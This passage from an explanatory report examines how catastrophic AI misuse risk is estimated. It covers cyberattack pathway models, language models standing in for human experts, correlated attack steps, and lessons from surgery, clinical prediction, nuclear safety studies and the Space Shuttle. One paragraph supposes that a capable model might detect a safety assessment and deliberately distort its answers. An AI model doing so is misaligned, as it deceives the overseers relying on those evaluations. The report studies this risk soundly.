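A pathway estimate also needs to include how many people attempt an attack and how much damage they do. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that tests of hacking ability leave out both. Criminals will adopt a model only if it makes their work cheaper, larger in scale, easier to start or harder to detect. The harm then depends on who adopts it and whether it enables new kinds of attack or brings in new attackers.

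Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. Language models write such messages well. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, yet the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group recorded a sudden drop after March 2023, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what limited the criminals.

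Testers may even have measured the wrong skill. The researcher Cormac Herley argued in 2012 that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, a model that writes a more convincing email could make some scams less efficient.

The phishing figures don't prove that models made no difference. Counts of reported attacks don't measure whether attacks succeeded more often or cost victims more. Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that criminals may have been slow to adopt the new tools. The figures also stop well before the models of 2026.

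Lukošiūtė and Swanda's own experiment shows how hard it is to cover a whole attack. They gave models 100 prompts written the way an attacker might ask an assistant for technical help. The models usually complied and were moderately accurate. Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk moderate because this help gives attackers only a limited advantage. But none of the prompts covered getting into a network or moving from one machine to another inside it.

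### Estimates for nine kinds of cyberattack

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the missing quantities by applying SaferAI's six-step method to nine scenarios. These range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The others are data theft with bought passwords, theft of passwords for resale, attacks that overload a website, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites.

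They used two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, to represent AI ability. BountyBench is a set of 40 real software flaws that a model has to find, exploit or fix. They compared a world without useful AI with two others. In one, AI had the best ability available in October 2025, when the leading models solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. In the other, a hypothetical model could solve everything in both benchmarks.

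With the AI of October 2025, expected yearly losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in phishing. Losses were significantly higher again with the hypothetical model. No single factor explained the increases across scenarios, although the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The results gave no clear sign that AI would help ransomware groups move from attacking small companies to attacking large ones.

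Murray and colleagues chart the size of each increase but advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. That advice seems right, given where the numbers came from. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who took part estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, produced the estimates for the other eight scenarios, and one human expert checked them for implausible values.

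The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 1. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI became able to solve harder tasks. In the combined result, a few very high values pulled the average increase in losses above the middle half of the simulated outcomes.

In a small panel, one expert can change such an average a lot. Suppose eight experts think AI will double the losses and one thinks it will multiply them by 50. Weighting them equally gives a multiplier of (8 × 2 + 50) / 9, or about 7, which none of the nine believes. Without the ninth expert, the report's headline figure would be 2.

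Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their answers were further from the group's average, as they should if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation between distance and width varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts did this and others hardly did. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the starting value without AI, perhaps because the expert had overlooked it. These checks can reveal careless answers, but the whole panel could pass them and still be wrong.

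The phishing result deserves particular doubt. It showed the largest increase, but phishing depends mainly on deceiving people, and neither benchmark tests that ability, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge. Claude's reasons for the estimate included help with writing personalised emails. Lukošiūtė and Swanda doubted that a similar step was holding criminals back. (Swanda is an author of both papers.) Claude's reasons also included help with researching targets, which may matter more. The estimate could be right, but a benchmark score does little to support it.

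In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the losses. Claude's explanation was that AI tools would get in the attackers' way or mislead them. Murray and colleagues found that the shape of the estimates was a second cause. In the extortion example, damage per success was most likely $2 million, but the average was $3 million because losses could reach $9 million. If Claude estimates that damage with AI is most likely $2.2 million, with a range of only $1.5 million to $3 million, the average is (1.5 + 4 × 2.2 + 3) / 6 = $2.2 million. The most likely damage rises by a tenth, but the average falls by about a quarter because the narrower range leaves out the worst cases.

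The reasoning behind an estimate can also become outdated within months. When explaining estimates for sabotage of large infrastructure, Claude repeatedly said that current AI, meaning AI in 2025, couldn't yet give meaningful help with sophisticated exploits. By the summer of 2026, Mythos had written working exploits on its own.

### Language models in place of experts

Murray and colleagues used a language model for estimates because their nine scenarios needed thousands of them. The ransomware scenario alone required 50 from each expert in each round. They described five imaginary cybersecurity experts to Claude and had it answer as each one. A second round didn't noticeably improve the answers, so they used only one round.

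In the scenario that both Claude and the human experts estimated, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The total risks sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. Smaller differences in the quantities can produce a gap this large because the quantities are multiplied together. If Claude's figures for attackers, attempts and damage were each 55% lower than the experts', its total risk would be 0.45³, or 9%, of theirs, even if they agreed on every probability.

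Quarks and colleagues saw something similar in earlier experiments in 2025, cited by Murray and colleagues. The language models gave estimates like those of the more cautious human experts. Jackson and colleagues conclude that this work shows that such estimates are internally coherent and plausible in direction, but not that they are accurate. Groups of human experts also disagreed with each other, so even a perfect match with one group wouldn't have shown that the models' estimates were accurate.

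The errors don't always go in the same direction. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) compares panels of five simulated experts with two human panels that had estimated a criminal's chance of developing malware with AI help. The human study was published after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorised its answers. Claude Opus 4.1 gave systematically higher estimates than the humans, differing from one panel by 12.8 percentage points on average. A regulator therefore can't correct for the use of language models by adding a fixed amount.

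Opus 4.1 ranked the tasks by risk in the same order as the human experts. The largest gap between their estimates was on a task called "Unbreakable", where the simulated experts gave 51–61% and the humans 30–39%. The human experts had noticed that competitors took a long time on this task even though it wasn't correspondingly difficult. The language models may have treated the long solving time as a sign of difficulty, a mistake that experience helps experts avoid.

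Simulated experts also agree with each other more than real ones do. This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because five descriptions given to one language model don't produce five independent opinions. If Claude is wrong about how ransomware groups recruit, all five simulated experts may repeat the error. In Murray and colleagues' study, Claude's ranges also did not widen steadily for more capable AI, although a model that doesn't exist yet should be harder to judge than a current one.

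Another problem was that Claude sometimes estimated less risk from an AI that could solve a harder task, even though it had been told that this AI could solve all the easier ones too. Perhaps Claude's estimates depended more on how relevant each task was to the attack than on its difficulty, or perhaps the official order of difficulty was wrong. Either way, an assessor couldn't rely on those estimates to show how risk grows with ability.

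Jackson and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the method is circular, because it uses a language model to estimate the danger of language models. In the cyber study, Claude Sonnet 4.5's Cybench score defined current AI, and the same model then estimated how much such an AI would help criminals. Language models had also ranked the BountyBench tasks by difficulty, and a human expert checked part of the ranking.

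The mildest version of this problem is a shared blind spot. A model that doesn't understand a kind of attack may be unable either to help with it or to recognise that another model could. More worryingly, a capable model might detect that it was taking part in a safety assessment and deliberately distort its answers. These studies contain no evidence of this, but agreement between several copies of the same model couldn't rule it out.

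Jackson and colleagues don't think circularity is a reason to abandon simulated experts, since there are too few real ones. Using models from several developers and having people check a random sample of estimates would help with blind spots. Testing the simulated experts on questions with known answers would also help. For now, they look most useful for drafting estimates and finding the ones an expert should review. Nobody has shown that they can replace the expert in a decision about releasing a model.

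### When steps succeed or fail together

Even good estimates for each step can produce a bad total. Suppose an attack has three steps, and Larch's developer doesn't know how good Larch is at this kind of work. Each step's probability of success is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, so it averages 0.5.

If the steps are unrelated, with Larch perhaps strong at one and weak at the next, the average chance of completing the attack is:

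0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

If one underlying skill determines all three, then either every step has a probability of 0.2 or every step has a probability of 0.8:

(0.2³ + 0.8³) / 2 = (0.008 + 0.512) / 2 = 26%

The estimates for the individual steps are the same in both cases, but the risk is more than twice as high in the second. The error grows with the number of steps, and with ten steps the first calculation gives 0.1% while the second gives 5.4%, which is more than fifty times as high. An assessor who divides an attack into many small steps and treats them as unrelated can make the risk of almost any catastrophe look negligible.

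The second case probably fits AI better. As Jackson and colleagues point out, a model that is good at creating malware, for example, is likely to be good at helping that malware avoid detection.

Multiplication gives the right answer if the experts estimate the probability of each step assuming that all the earlier ones succeeded. In the example, the first step has a probability of 0.5. Success there suggests that Larch is good at this work, which raises the probability of the second step to 0.68. After two successes, the third has a probability of about 0.76. The product is 0.5 × 0.68 × 0.76, or 26% again.

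Experts have to make those adjustments in their heads, and few people would move from 50% to 68% and then 76% without calculating them. Murray and colleagues ask for each step's probability given success at the step just before it. An expert who took this literally would give 68% for the third step too, for a total of 23%, which is much better than 12.5% but still a little low. Their estimates also depend on the benchmark score, which captures only part of the skill that the steps share.

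An assessor can also model the connection directly. Touzet and colleagues suggest using Bayesian networks or copulas. A copula is a function that combines separate probability distributions and specifies how strongly the variables move together. Both methods require an estimate of the strength of each connection. If the developer thought Larch's skills were equally likely to be unrelated or fully shared, the answer would be halfway between 12.5% and 26%, or about 19%. Jackson and colleagues warn that these estimates can be so uncertain that they cancel the benefit of including them. A simple alternative is to calculate the total under each assumption, unrelated and fully shared, and publish both results.

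### Checking an estimate without a catastrophe

An insurer can compare a model of flood risk with records of past floods. Jackson and colleagues explain that models of catastrophic AI risk can't be checked this way because the catastrophes haven't happened and near misses are poorly documented. Waiting for enough catastrophes to test a model would defeat the model's purpose.

In their paper on the six-step method, Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on the risk. That limit is loose. If a certain kind of attack hasn't happened for 30 years, its yearly probability could still be as high as about 10%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. In the first section's example, Larch raised the yearly chance of mass death from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 4,000. Ruling out even the higher figure this way would take about 12,000 years without such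 an event.

Ordinary cybercrime offers a better test because it happens all the time. If a pathway model implied that AI would multiply ransomware losses by ten, and losses stayed flat, assessors would know to look for a mistake. But Jackson and colleagues point out that sources differ widely on how much damage attacks cause, and that public lists of software flaws usually don't record whether AI helped to exploit them. Victims may hide attacks to protect their reputations, and criminals rarely publicise their failures. A model that predicted everyday losses well could still be badly wrong about a rare attack that causes a thousand times more damage.

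A total that covers only the modelled pathways may be only a lower bound on the risk. Suppose Larch's developer accepts a yearly risk of 0.1% and its nine scenarios add up to 0.06%. The total risk is acceptable only if the other pathways add no more than 0.04%, and the nine scenarios don't show whether that is true. Trying to model each scenario accurately can leave even more pathways out. Murray and colleagues often had to narrow a scenario to estimate it better, which left more of cybercrime outside the nine.

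However, a total that leaves out scenarios is a true lower bound only if the estimates for the included ones aren't too high. Murray and colleagues may overestimate these, because they assume that attackers can use all of a model's abilities despite any safeguards, and they don't model how defenders would respond. No one knows whether any overestimate is larger than the risk left out. A developer facing an alarming result could reasonably ask for an estimate that includes its safeguards, but this objection wouldn't show that the missing scenarios were harmless.

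More detail doesn't necessarily make an estimate more accurate. Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants worried about a "false sense of accuracy" when a complex model rests on poor data. Suppose each step's estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the errors are unrelated, some cancel out, and the typical error for ten steps is a factor of about 3.6. If all ten are wrong by that much in the same direction, the total is wrong by a factor of 58, compared with at most 3.4 for three steps. Splitting the attack into ten steps helps only if the experts know more about the small steps than about the large ones, and a shared mistake about AI ability could cancel that benefit.

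### Which decisions can such estimates support?

An assessor who can't compare an estimate with outcomes can still use sensitivity analysis to find out how much the estimate changes when its inputs change. In the extortion example, suppose the developer accepts at most $20 million of expected damage a year. If the chance of taking the data unnoticed is between 0.35 and 0.7, and everything else stays the same, the expected damage is between $7 million and $14 million. No value in that range changes the decision, so the developer doesn't need a more exact figure for that step. But if the average damage per success is more than about $3.3 million instead of $2 million, the total exceeds the limit.

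This analysis works best when it varies several estimates at once, since two changes that are harmless separately may together exceed the limit. It covers only the numbers already in the model. Jackson and colleagues also suggest checking whether the factors keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the estimates. If attackers' access to Larch is the most important factor under one panel's estimates and the least important under another's, the developer should hesitate to base its safeguards on either ranking.

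Another partial remedy is to have several teams build different models of the same risk. When their results differ, comparing their assumptions can show why. Jackson and colleagues also suggest averaging the models, as weather forecasters do, and giving more weight to those that predict better. Forecasters can set those weights by checking predictions against each day's weather, but there is no comparable record for catastrophes, so the weights would be another expert judgement. Teams that used the same benchmarks and consulted the same experts could also agree because they share a mistake, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the estimate is right.

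Models that disagree about the total may still rank the options in the same order, as with closing accounts and refusal training in the previous section. There is some evidence that rankings are more reliable than the probabilities themselves. In *Scalable Delphi*, Opus 4.1 overestimated the probabilities but matched the human panels' order. In the cyber study, however, Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes reversed the order of harder and easier tasks. A ranking also leaves out any safeguard that nobody thought of, and the best option on the list may not be good enough.

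Trials can check individual parts of a model, which Jackson and colleagues call partial validation. For example, Hong and colleagues' range of 0.74 to 2.62 would count against an expert's claim that mid-2025 models tripled a novice's chance of success at a typical laboratory task. The range would be consistent with an estimate of 1.5 times or of no effect. A larger trial could distinguish between those two estimates, and it would probably improve a pathway estimate more than another round of opinions from the same experts.

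Workshop participants also wanted assessors to record the assumptions behind each number and revisit them when something relevant changes, such as the release of a much more capable model. If someone had recorded "AI can't help with sophisticated exploits" beside the infrastructure estimate, assessors would have known which figures to redo as soon as they heard the news about Mythos.

With these checks, pathway estimates seem good enough to help a developer choose between safeguards, decide what to test next and identify the assumptions experts disagree about. Murray and colleagues recommend using their results for this kind of relative comparison. These uses don't require very accurate estimates, because a wrong estimate usually means spending money on the second-best safeguard.

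Estimates can also justify holding a model back. If several teams with different assumptions all put the risk far above the developer's tolerance, the scenarios they left out can only add to it. The developer can respond by showing that its safeguards reduce the risk enough. An estimate slightly above the limit is much weaker evidence, because estimates from human experts and a language model differed by more than a factor of ten.

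The same estimates are much weaker evidence that a model is safe enough to release. Showing that requires an upper bound on the total risk, and neither sensitivity analysis nor agreement between teams can bound the risk from pathways that nobody has modelled. A bottleneck assessment can bound the risk from one pathway, as long as attackers can't get around the bottleneck. To bound the risk from the whole model this way, the developer would have to show that every other serious pathway has a bottleneck too.

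## What have other high-risk fields learned about checklists and pathway models?

Nobody can check AI ratings or pathway estimates against a record of AI catastrophes, but surgeons, psychologists and nuclear engineers have used similar methods for decades and could sometimes check the results. Their lessons apply only partly to AI, because they worked on repeated tasks or with machines whose parts engineers had designed and tested.

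### A surgical checklist in eight hospitals

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist requires an operating team to pause before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. The team goes through the checklist's 19 items aloud, including everyone's name and role, the site of the operation, whether the patient has had antibiotics in the past hour and whether the sponge count is complete.

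Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in rural Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

They also tracked six of the safety steps. Staff completed all six for 34% of patients before the change and 57% after it. But changes in completing these steps don't fully explain the results at individual hospitals. At one hospital, the share of patients who got antibiotics on time rose from 30% to 96% and, as expected, wound infections fell, from 20.5% to 3.6%. At another, staff completed all six steps for 94% of patients both before and after the change, yet complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%.

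Something else must explain the second hospital's improvement. The introductions and briefings may have helped people speak up. The improvement may also have been due to chance or the Hawthorne effect, in which people do better because they know someone is studying them. Haynes and colleagues found that an observer's presence in the room did not affect the results, but the staff presumably knew about the study either way.

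### Why did Ontario see so little change?

Hospitals in Ontario adopted surgical checklists between 2008 and 2010, as the provincial government prepared to publish how often each hospital used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared outcomes at 101 hospitals over three months before adoption and three months after, covering more than 215,000 operations. The risk of death fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the risk of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

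Atul Gawande, who helped develop the checklist and co-wrote the eight-hospital study, replied in *When checklists work and when they don't* that the study by Urbach and colleagues was too small to detect the 9% fall in deaths it had measured. Urbach and colleagues had argued that a sample of their size would have revealed an effect as large as the one in the eight-hospital study. Both points are right, because their 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.80 to 1.03. The checklists may have cut deaths by a fifth or not at all, but they almost certainly didn't halve them.

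Ontario's patients also had less to gain. About 61% of them had outpatient surgery, compared with 10% in the earlier study's eight hospitals. Most of the fall in deaths in that study came from the four hospitals in poorer countries, where the rate fell from 2.1% to 1.0%. In the four hospitals in richer countries, it fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance. But patients having less to gain can't be the whole explanation, because complications in the richer countries' hospitals fell clearly, from 10.3% to 7.1%.

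Another possibility is that many surgical teams in Ontario weren't really using the checklist. Hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations from July 2010 onwards, but these were self-reports. Gawande points to Britain, where almost all hospitals said they had adopted the checklist, but observers found that teams followed its critical elements in only 9% of cases. In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015), Leape, a pioneer of patient safety research, argued that the checklist is a tool for making everyone in the room feel responsible. He thought Ontario's hospitals had meant well but lacked the training and support to change how their teams worked.

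Urbach and colleagues suggested instead that earlier studies had overstated the checklist's benefit. Before-and-after studies have no control group, and hospitals that see an improvement are more likely to publish it. In Ontario, six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after adopting the checklist and three had significantly more. Publishing only the six hospitals' results would have made the checklist look more effective than it was.

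A randomised trial helps to separate these explanations. In *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues introduced the checklist to five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals in random order, so the specialties still waiting for it served as a comparison.

| Study | Design | Deaths | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | 8 hospitals, before and after | 1.5% to 0.8% | 11.0% to 7.0% |
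| Urbach and colleagues | 101 hospitals, before and after | 0.71% to 0.65% (not significant) | 3.86% to 3.82% (not significant) |
| Haugen and colleagues | 2 hospitals, random order | 1.6% to 1.0% (not significant) | 19.9% to 11.5% |

The Norwegian figures from after the checklist's introduction cover only operations in which the team used all three parts. That could make the checklist look more effective than it was, since teams may skip it when an operation is already going badly. But when Haugen and colleagues counted every operation after the introduction, complications still fell by 7.5 percentage points, compared with 8.4 when they counted only operations that used the full checklist.

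*Safety of surgery* (González Mariño, 2024) reviewed three meta-analyses of the WHO surgical checklist. All three linked the checklist to fewer deaths and complications, but the review rated confidence in their results as critically low because of flaws in the meta-analyses, including how they combined studies and assessed publication bias. Most of the underlying studies were also observational. The checklist probably does prevent complications when teams use it properly, but the claim that it halves deaths looks much weaker.

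### Prompting an action and grading a risk

The surgical checklist applies to operations, which surgeons worldwide perform more than 200 million times a year. Researchers already knew that timely antibiotics prevent infections, so an item about antibiotics prompts someone to give them while they can still help. If the item doesn't help, hospitals can find out within weeks by counting infections.

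An item such as "Are biological risks tested?" on a rating of an AI company works differently from an item on a surgical checklist. The grader scores it after the company has written its policy, and a tick doesn't improve the test. Nobody has measured whether companies that earn the tick cause less harm. The success of the surgical checklist is therefore very little evidence that a rubric can measure catastrophic risk.

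Ontario's published compliance figures are a closer parallel to the AI ratings. A patient choosing a hospital could have seen scores near 100% almost everywhere and learned nothing about how carefully each team used the checklist. A regulator that relies on AI companies' own reports could face the same problem.

Some work at AI companies does resemble surgery, though. Before each release, staff have to confirm that the tests ran on the final version of the model, that the filters are on for every route by which customers reach it, and that someone on duty can shut it down. These steps are easy to forget under time pressure, and a short list that two people read aloud might well prevent mistakes. When Koessler and Schuett chose methods for catastrophic AI risk, they left out techniques for making people reliable at routine tasks, but they noted that such techniques might become more relevant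 later.

### Fixed rules against expert judgement

A rating also combines many facts into one verdict, a step psychologists have studied separately. They call it clinical prediction when a person weighs the facts in their head, and mechanical prediction when a formula does it. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies comparing the two and found that the formula was almost always at least as accurate.

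In 2000, Grove, Zald and colleagues published *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis of studies comparing experts' predictions about human health and behaviour with those made by formulas. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the experts were substantially better in only 6% to 16%. In the rest the two did about equally well.

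This gives only limited support for scoring AI companies with a rubric instead of asking experts, because the people who build these formulas usually fit them to known outcomes. To predict which patients will return to hospital, for example, a statistician takes the records of thousands of past patients and chooses the weights for age, diagnosis and so on that best separate those who returned from those who didn't. A common rule of thumb in medical statistics is to have at least ten cases of the outcome per weight, so fitting the 65 criteria in SaferAI's rubric this way would require data from about 650 AI catastrophes.

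A rubric may still be useful even if nobody has fitted its weights. The psychologist Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that adding up the relevant facts with equal weights often predicted outcomes better than experts did. This is because a formula treats cases more consistently than people do.

But Dawes's formulas worked because each fact predicted the outcome and the researcher knew in which direction. For the items in an AI rubric, both are still guesses. A detailed safety framework might be associated with lower risk because careful companies write more, or with higher risk if the companies with the most dangerous models have the most to explain. If a rubric scores an item in the wrong direction, equal weighting won't correct the error.

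The research on prediction supports using a fixed formula to turn scores into a grade. That favours SaferAI's fixed weights over the Future of Life Institute's approach of letting each reviewer choose the weights. Formulas fitted to past data could also be useful where many outcomes have been recorded, such as in predicting which accounts will misuse a model. But the research gives no reason to trust either a formula or an expert to estimate the chance of an unprecedented event.

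### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear engineers in the 1970s also had few disasters to learn from, so they tried to calculate the risk. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which Jackson and colleagues describe as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of catastrophic failure in a complex system. The study team, led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, analysed two American reactors and estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

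The team had never seen a large power reactor melt down, but it had records of how often pumps, valves and generators failed. It broke a meltdown into these ordinary failures and combined their probabilities. The study's summary concluded that accidents at 100 reactors were about as likely as falling meteorites to kill 100 or more people.

In 1978 a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study for the commission. The reviewers considered the basic method sound and a real advance, but they couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. They concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, partly because data were thin and it was difficult to estimate how often one cause would disable several safety systems at once.

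A fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had been an example of such a cause. In March 1975, a worker using a candle to check for air leaks set fire to the insulation around some electrical cables. The fire disabled many of one reactor's safety systems at once, including emergency cooling. An analyst who had multiplied the failure rates of the separate systems would have called that combination almost impossible.

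The commission accepted the criticism. In January 1979 it withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable.

The lesson about uncertainty matters even more for AI. Rasmussen's team knew how its reactors worked and had failure data for their parts, but its uncertainty ranges were still too narrow. AI assessors often have only test scores and expert opinion. If an AI pathway estimate has an uncertainty range of a factor of ten, the range should probably be wider.

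### What Three Mile Island showed

Two months after the commission's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost the normal water supply to its steam generators. A relief valve opened, as it should have, but then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, though little radiation escaped.

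Before the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a very large pipe. The Reactor Safety Study had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk, and the accident began with a small leak. President Carter's commission on the accident said that, based on the study, the industry should have expected such an accident within the roughly 400 reactor-years that American plants had already run.

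The study had not foreseen everything. Three Mile Island had a different design from the two reactors Rasmussen's team examined. The team had also paid much more attention to operators forgetting a step than to them switching off a working safety system because they misunderstood what was happening. An analyst following the study closely would have worried about stuck valves, but might have overlooked the dial that misled the operators.

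The accident doesn't show whether the total was right. At 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one melted core in 400 reactor-years is about 2%. At 1 in 2,000, it is about 18%. The accident was therefore about nine times as likely under the higher rate, which is a good reason to shift towards that rate but not enough to confirm it. A first AI disaster could leave the same uncertainty about a pathway model's estimate.

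### Several teams, one system

Lewis's group judged one team's work. In a more revealing exercise in the 1980s, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra, Italy, gave several teams the same nuclear safety system and asked each to estimate how likely it was to fail.

In the first exercise, on a backup water supply for a French reactor, the teams' estimates differed by more than a factor of ten. The organisers then narrowed the teams' choices to find out why. When the teams used a common fault tree, the spread shrank, and when they also used common data, it almost disappeared. The differences therefore came from the teams' choices rather than their arithmetic. They had disagreed about what to put in the tree, how finely to divide the system, which failures could happen together and which failure rates applied.

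Just one of those choices can make a big difference. Suppose a backup system has two pumps, each of which fails 1 time in 100, and the system works if either pump does. A team that treats the failures as independent gets a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Another team assumes that a tenth of pump failures come from a cause that stops both pumps, such as dirty water:

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.00108

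That is about 1 in 900, eleven times the first figure, with the same data about each pump. Later Ispra exercises covered such common causes and human error. The estimates for human error varied by orders of magnitude, even between teams that used the same method.

In SaferAI's work on cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues built the risk models and then asked experts to fill in the numbers, so the experts' disagreement measured only part of the uncertainty. Other researchers might have divided the attacks differently or assumed other links between the steps, and the Ispra results suggest that these choices could matter as much as the numbers.

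The Ispra design would be easy to copy. A government institute could give five teams the same AI model, the same test results and the same harm to assess, and forbid them to confer until they had finished. It could then repeat the exercise with every team using the same pathways, and finally with the same pathways and the same evidence. A regulator would learn whether a verdict of "below the risk tolerance" depended mostly on which team had done the work, though not which team was right.

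The same institute could test a rubric in parallel by giving it to five pairs of graders. The graders would probably agree more closely than the modelling teams, because the rubric's designer has already made most of the choices that the Ispra teams had to make themselves. Their agreement would not show whether the designer had chosen well.

### The Space Shuttle and the assessor's position

The Ispra teams had no obvious stake in the answer, but people inside an organisation often do. After the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers to investigate. In an appendix to its report, the physicist Richard Feynman, a commission member, wrote about how NASA estimated the Shuttle's reliability.

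Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. The higher figures came from working engineers and the very low ones from management. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

He recorded a similar pattern for the main engines alone:

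| Who made the estimate | Chance of engine failure |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

NASA eventually flew 135 Shuttle missions and lost two, Challenger and then Columbia in 2003. If the chance of losing a Shuttle had been 1 in 100 per flight, the probability of two or more losses would have been about 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million. The record is strong evidence against management's figure for the whole Shuttle. It doesn't show who was right about the engines, because neither loss began with an engine failure.

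Feynman suggested that managers may have wanted to reassure the government, which paid for the programme, or may have sincerely believed their figure because they communicated so badly with their own engineers. The second explanation is more worrying for anyone who relies on an assessor's honesty, because an honest manager would still have given the wrong figure.

AI companies face similar pressures. The company that wants to release a model usually also decides how dangerous it is, and at Meta two executives assign the initial risk level. One remedy is to collect risk estimates separately and anonymously from the people who ran the tests and the people who approve the release, then publish both. If the testers put the risk at 1 in 100 and the executives put it at 1 in 100,000, outsiders would at least know to question the difference.

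An assessor's position can affect checklist results too. Ontario's hospitals reported nearly perfect compliance with their own checklists, and an AI company grading itself could easily do the same. But outsiders can check many checklist items against documents, while the reasons for a manager's estimate of "1 in 100,000" may not be written down.

### Finding weak points without a reliable total

Nuclear regulators kept using pathway models after they stopped trusting the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of total risk. In 1988 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked the operators of every US nuclear plant to look for weak points that could lead to a severe accident. Operators could fix a badly placed valve or cable without knowing whether the plant's total risk was 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 50,000.

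Some weak points are visible before anyone adds numbers to the tree. Engineers look for minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the unwanted event. Suppose someone at Larch's developer draws a fault tree for a novice getting help with producing a virus and finds two cut sets:

- Larch fails to refuse, and the monitoring team misses the account.
- A thief copies Larch and puts it online.

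The first route needs two failures but the second needs only one, because the developer can't monitor a stolen copy or ban its users. This gives the developer a good reason to examine its security, whether experts put the chance of theft at 1% or 5%, as long as they can rule out that the chance is negligible.

Many checklists include an item on security, but the tree also shows why security matters so much for this harm and that better monitoring can't make up for a theft.

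The method transfers imperfectly even for this purpose. Jackson and colleagues point out that classical risk assessment assumes analysts can identify in advance most of the ways a system might fail. Language models work in open-ended settings, and their output can be wrong without looking wrong. Koessler and Schuett think fault and event trees may be too simplistic on their own for catastrophic AI risk, because technical failures interact with economic and political events. Any weak points that a tree reveals are still worth fixing, but a tree may show none only because the analyst didn't think of the right failure.

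Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine estimates of likelihood with deterministic requirements, which a system must meet however unlikely the accident. American reactor designers, for example, must show that key safety systems still work after any single component fails. An inspector can treat this requirement as a checklist item, but it comes from thinking about how accidents happen.

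AI developers can't yet give that kind of guarantee for a model's behaviour. Touzet and colleagues explain that engineers produce a model by fitting billions of numbers to data, rather than by assembling parts they understand. Developers could still meet strict requirements for the systems around the model. They could show, for example, that no single employee can copy Larch, or that one broken filter wouldn't give every customer unrestricted access. An inspector could test both claims without knowing the probability of a catastrophe.

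## Should the assessors be generalists or specialists?

Some parts of an assessment suit generalists, who are skilled in auditing, forecasting or risk management, and others suit specialists in a field such as virology. An inspector who understands computer security can confirm that no single employee can copy Larch, even if she knows nothing about viruses. But judging whether Larch could help a novice succeed in growing a virus requires knowing where novices usually go wrong, which people mostly learn in a laboratory.

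### What each task requires

| Task | Example | Knowledge it needs most |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that the company followed its process | Did the biology tests run on the version of Larch that customers use? | How to sample records, interview staff and trace a claim to its source |
| Finding pathways | How else could someone use Larch to start an outbreak? | The domain, and how people use AI in practice |
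| Judging whether a step is feasible | Could a novice produce enough virus with Larch's help? | Hands-on experience of that step |
| Estimating probabilities | How many people a year would try? | Forecasting skill, and records of similar events |
| Challenging the developer's argument | Does a failed test show that Larch can't help? | How tests go wrong, and which assumptions the domain makes doubtful |

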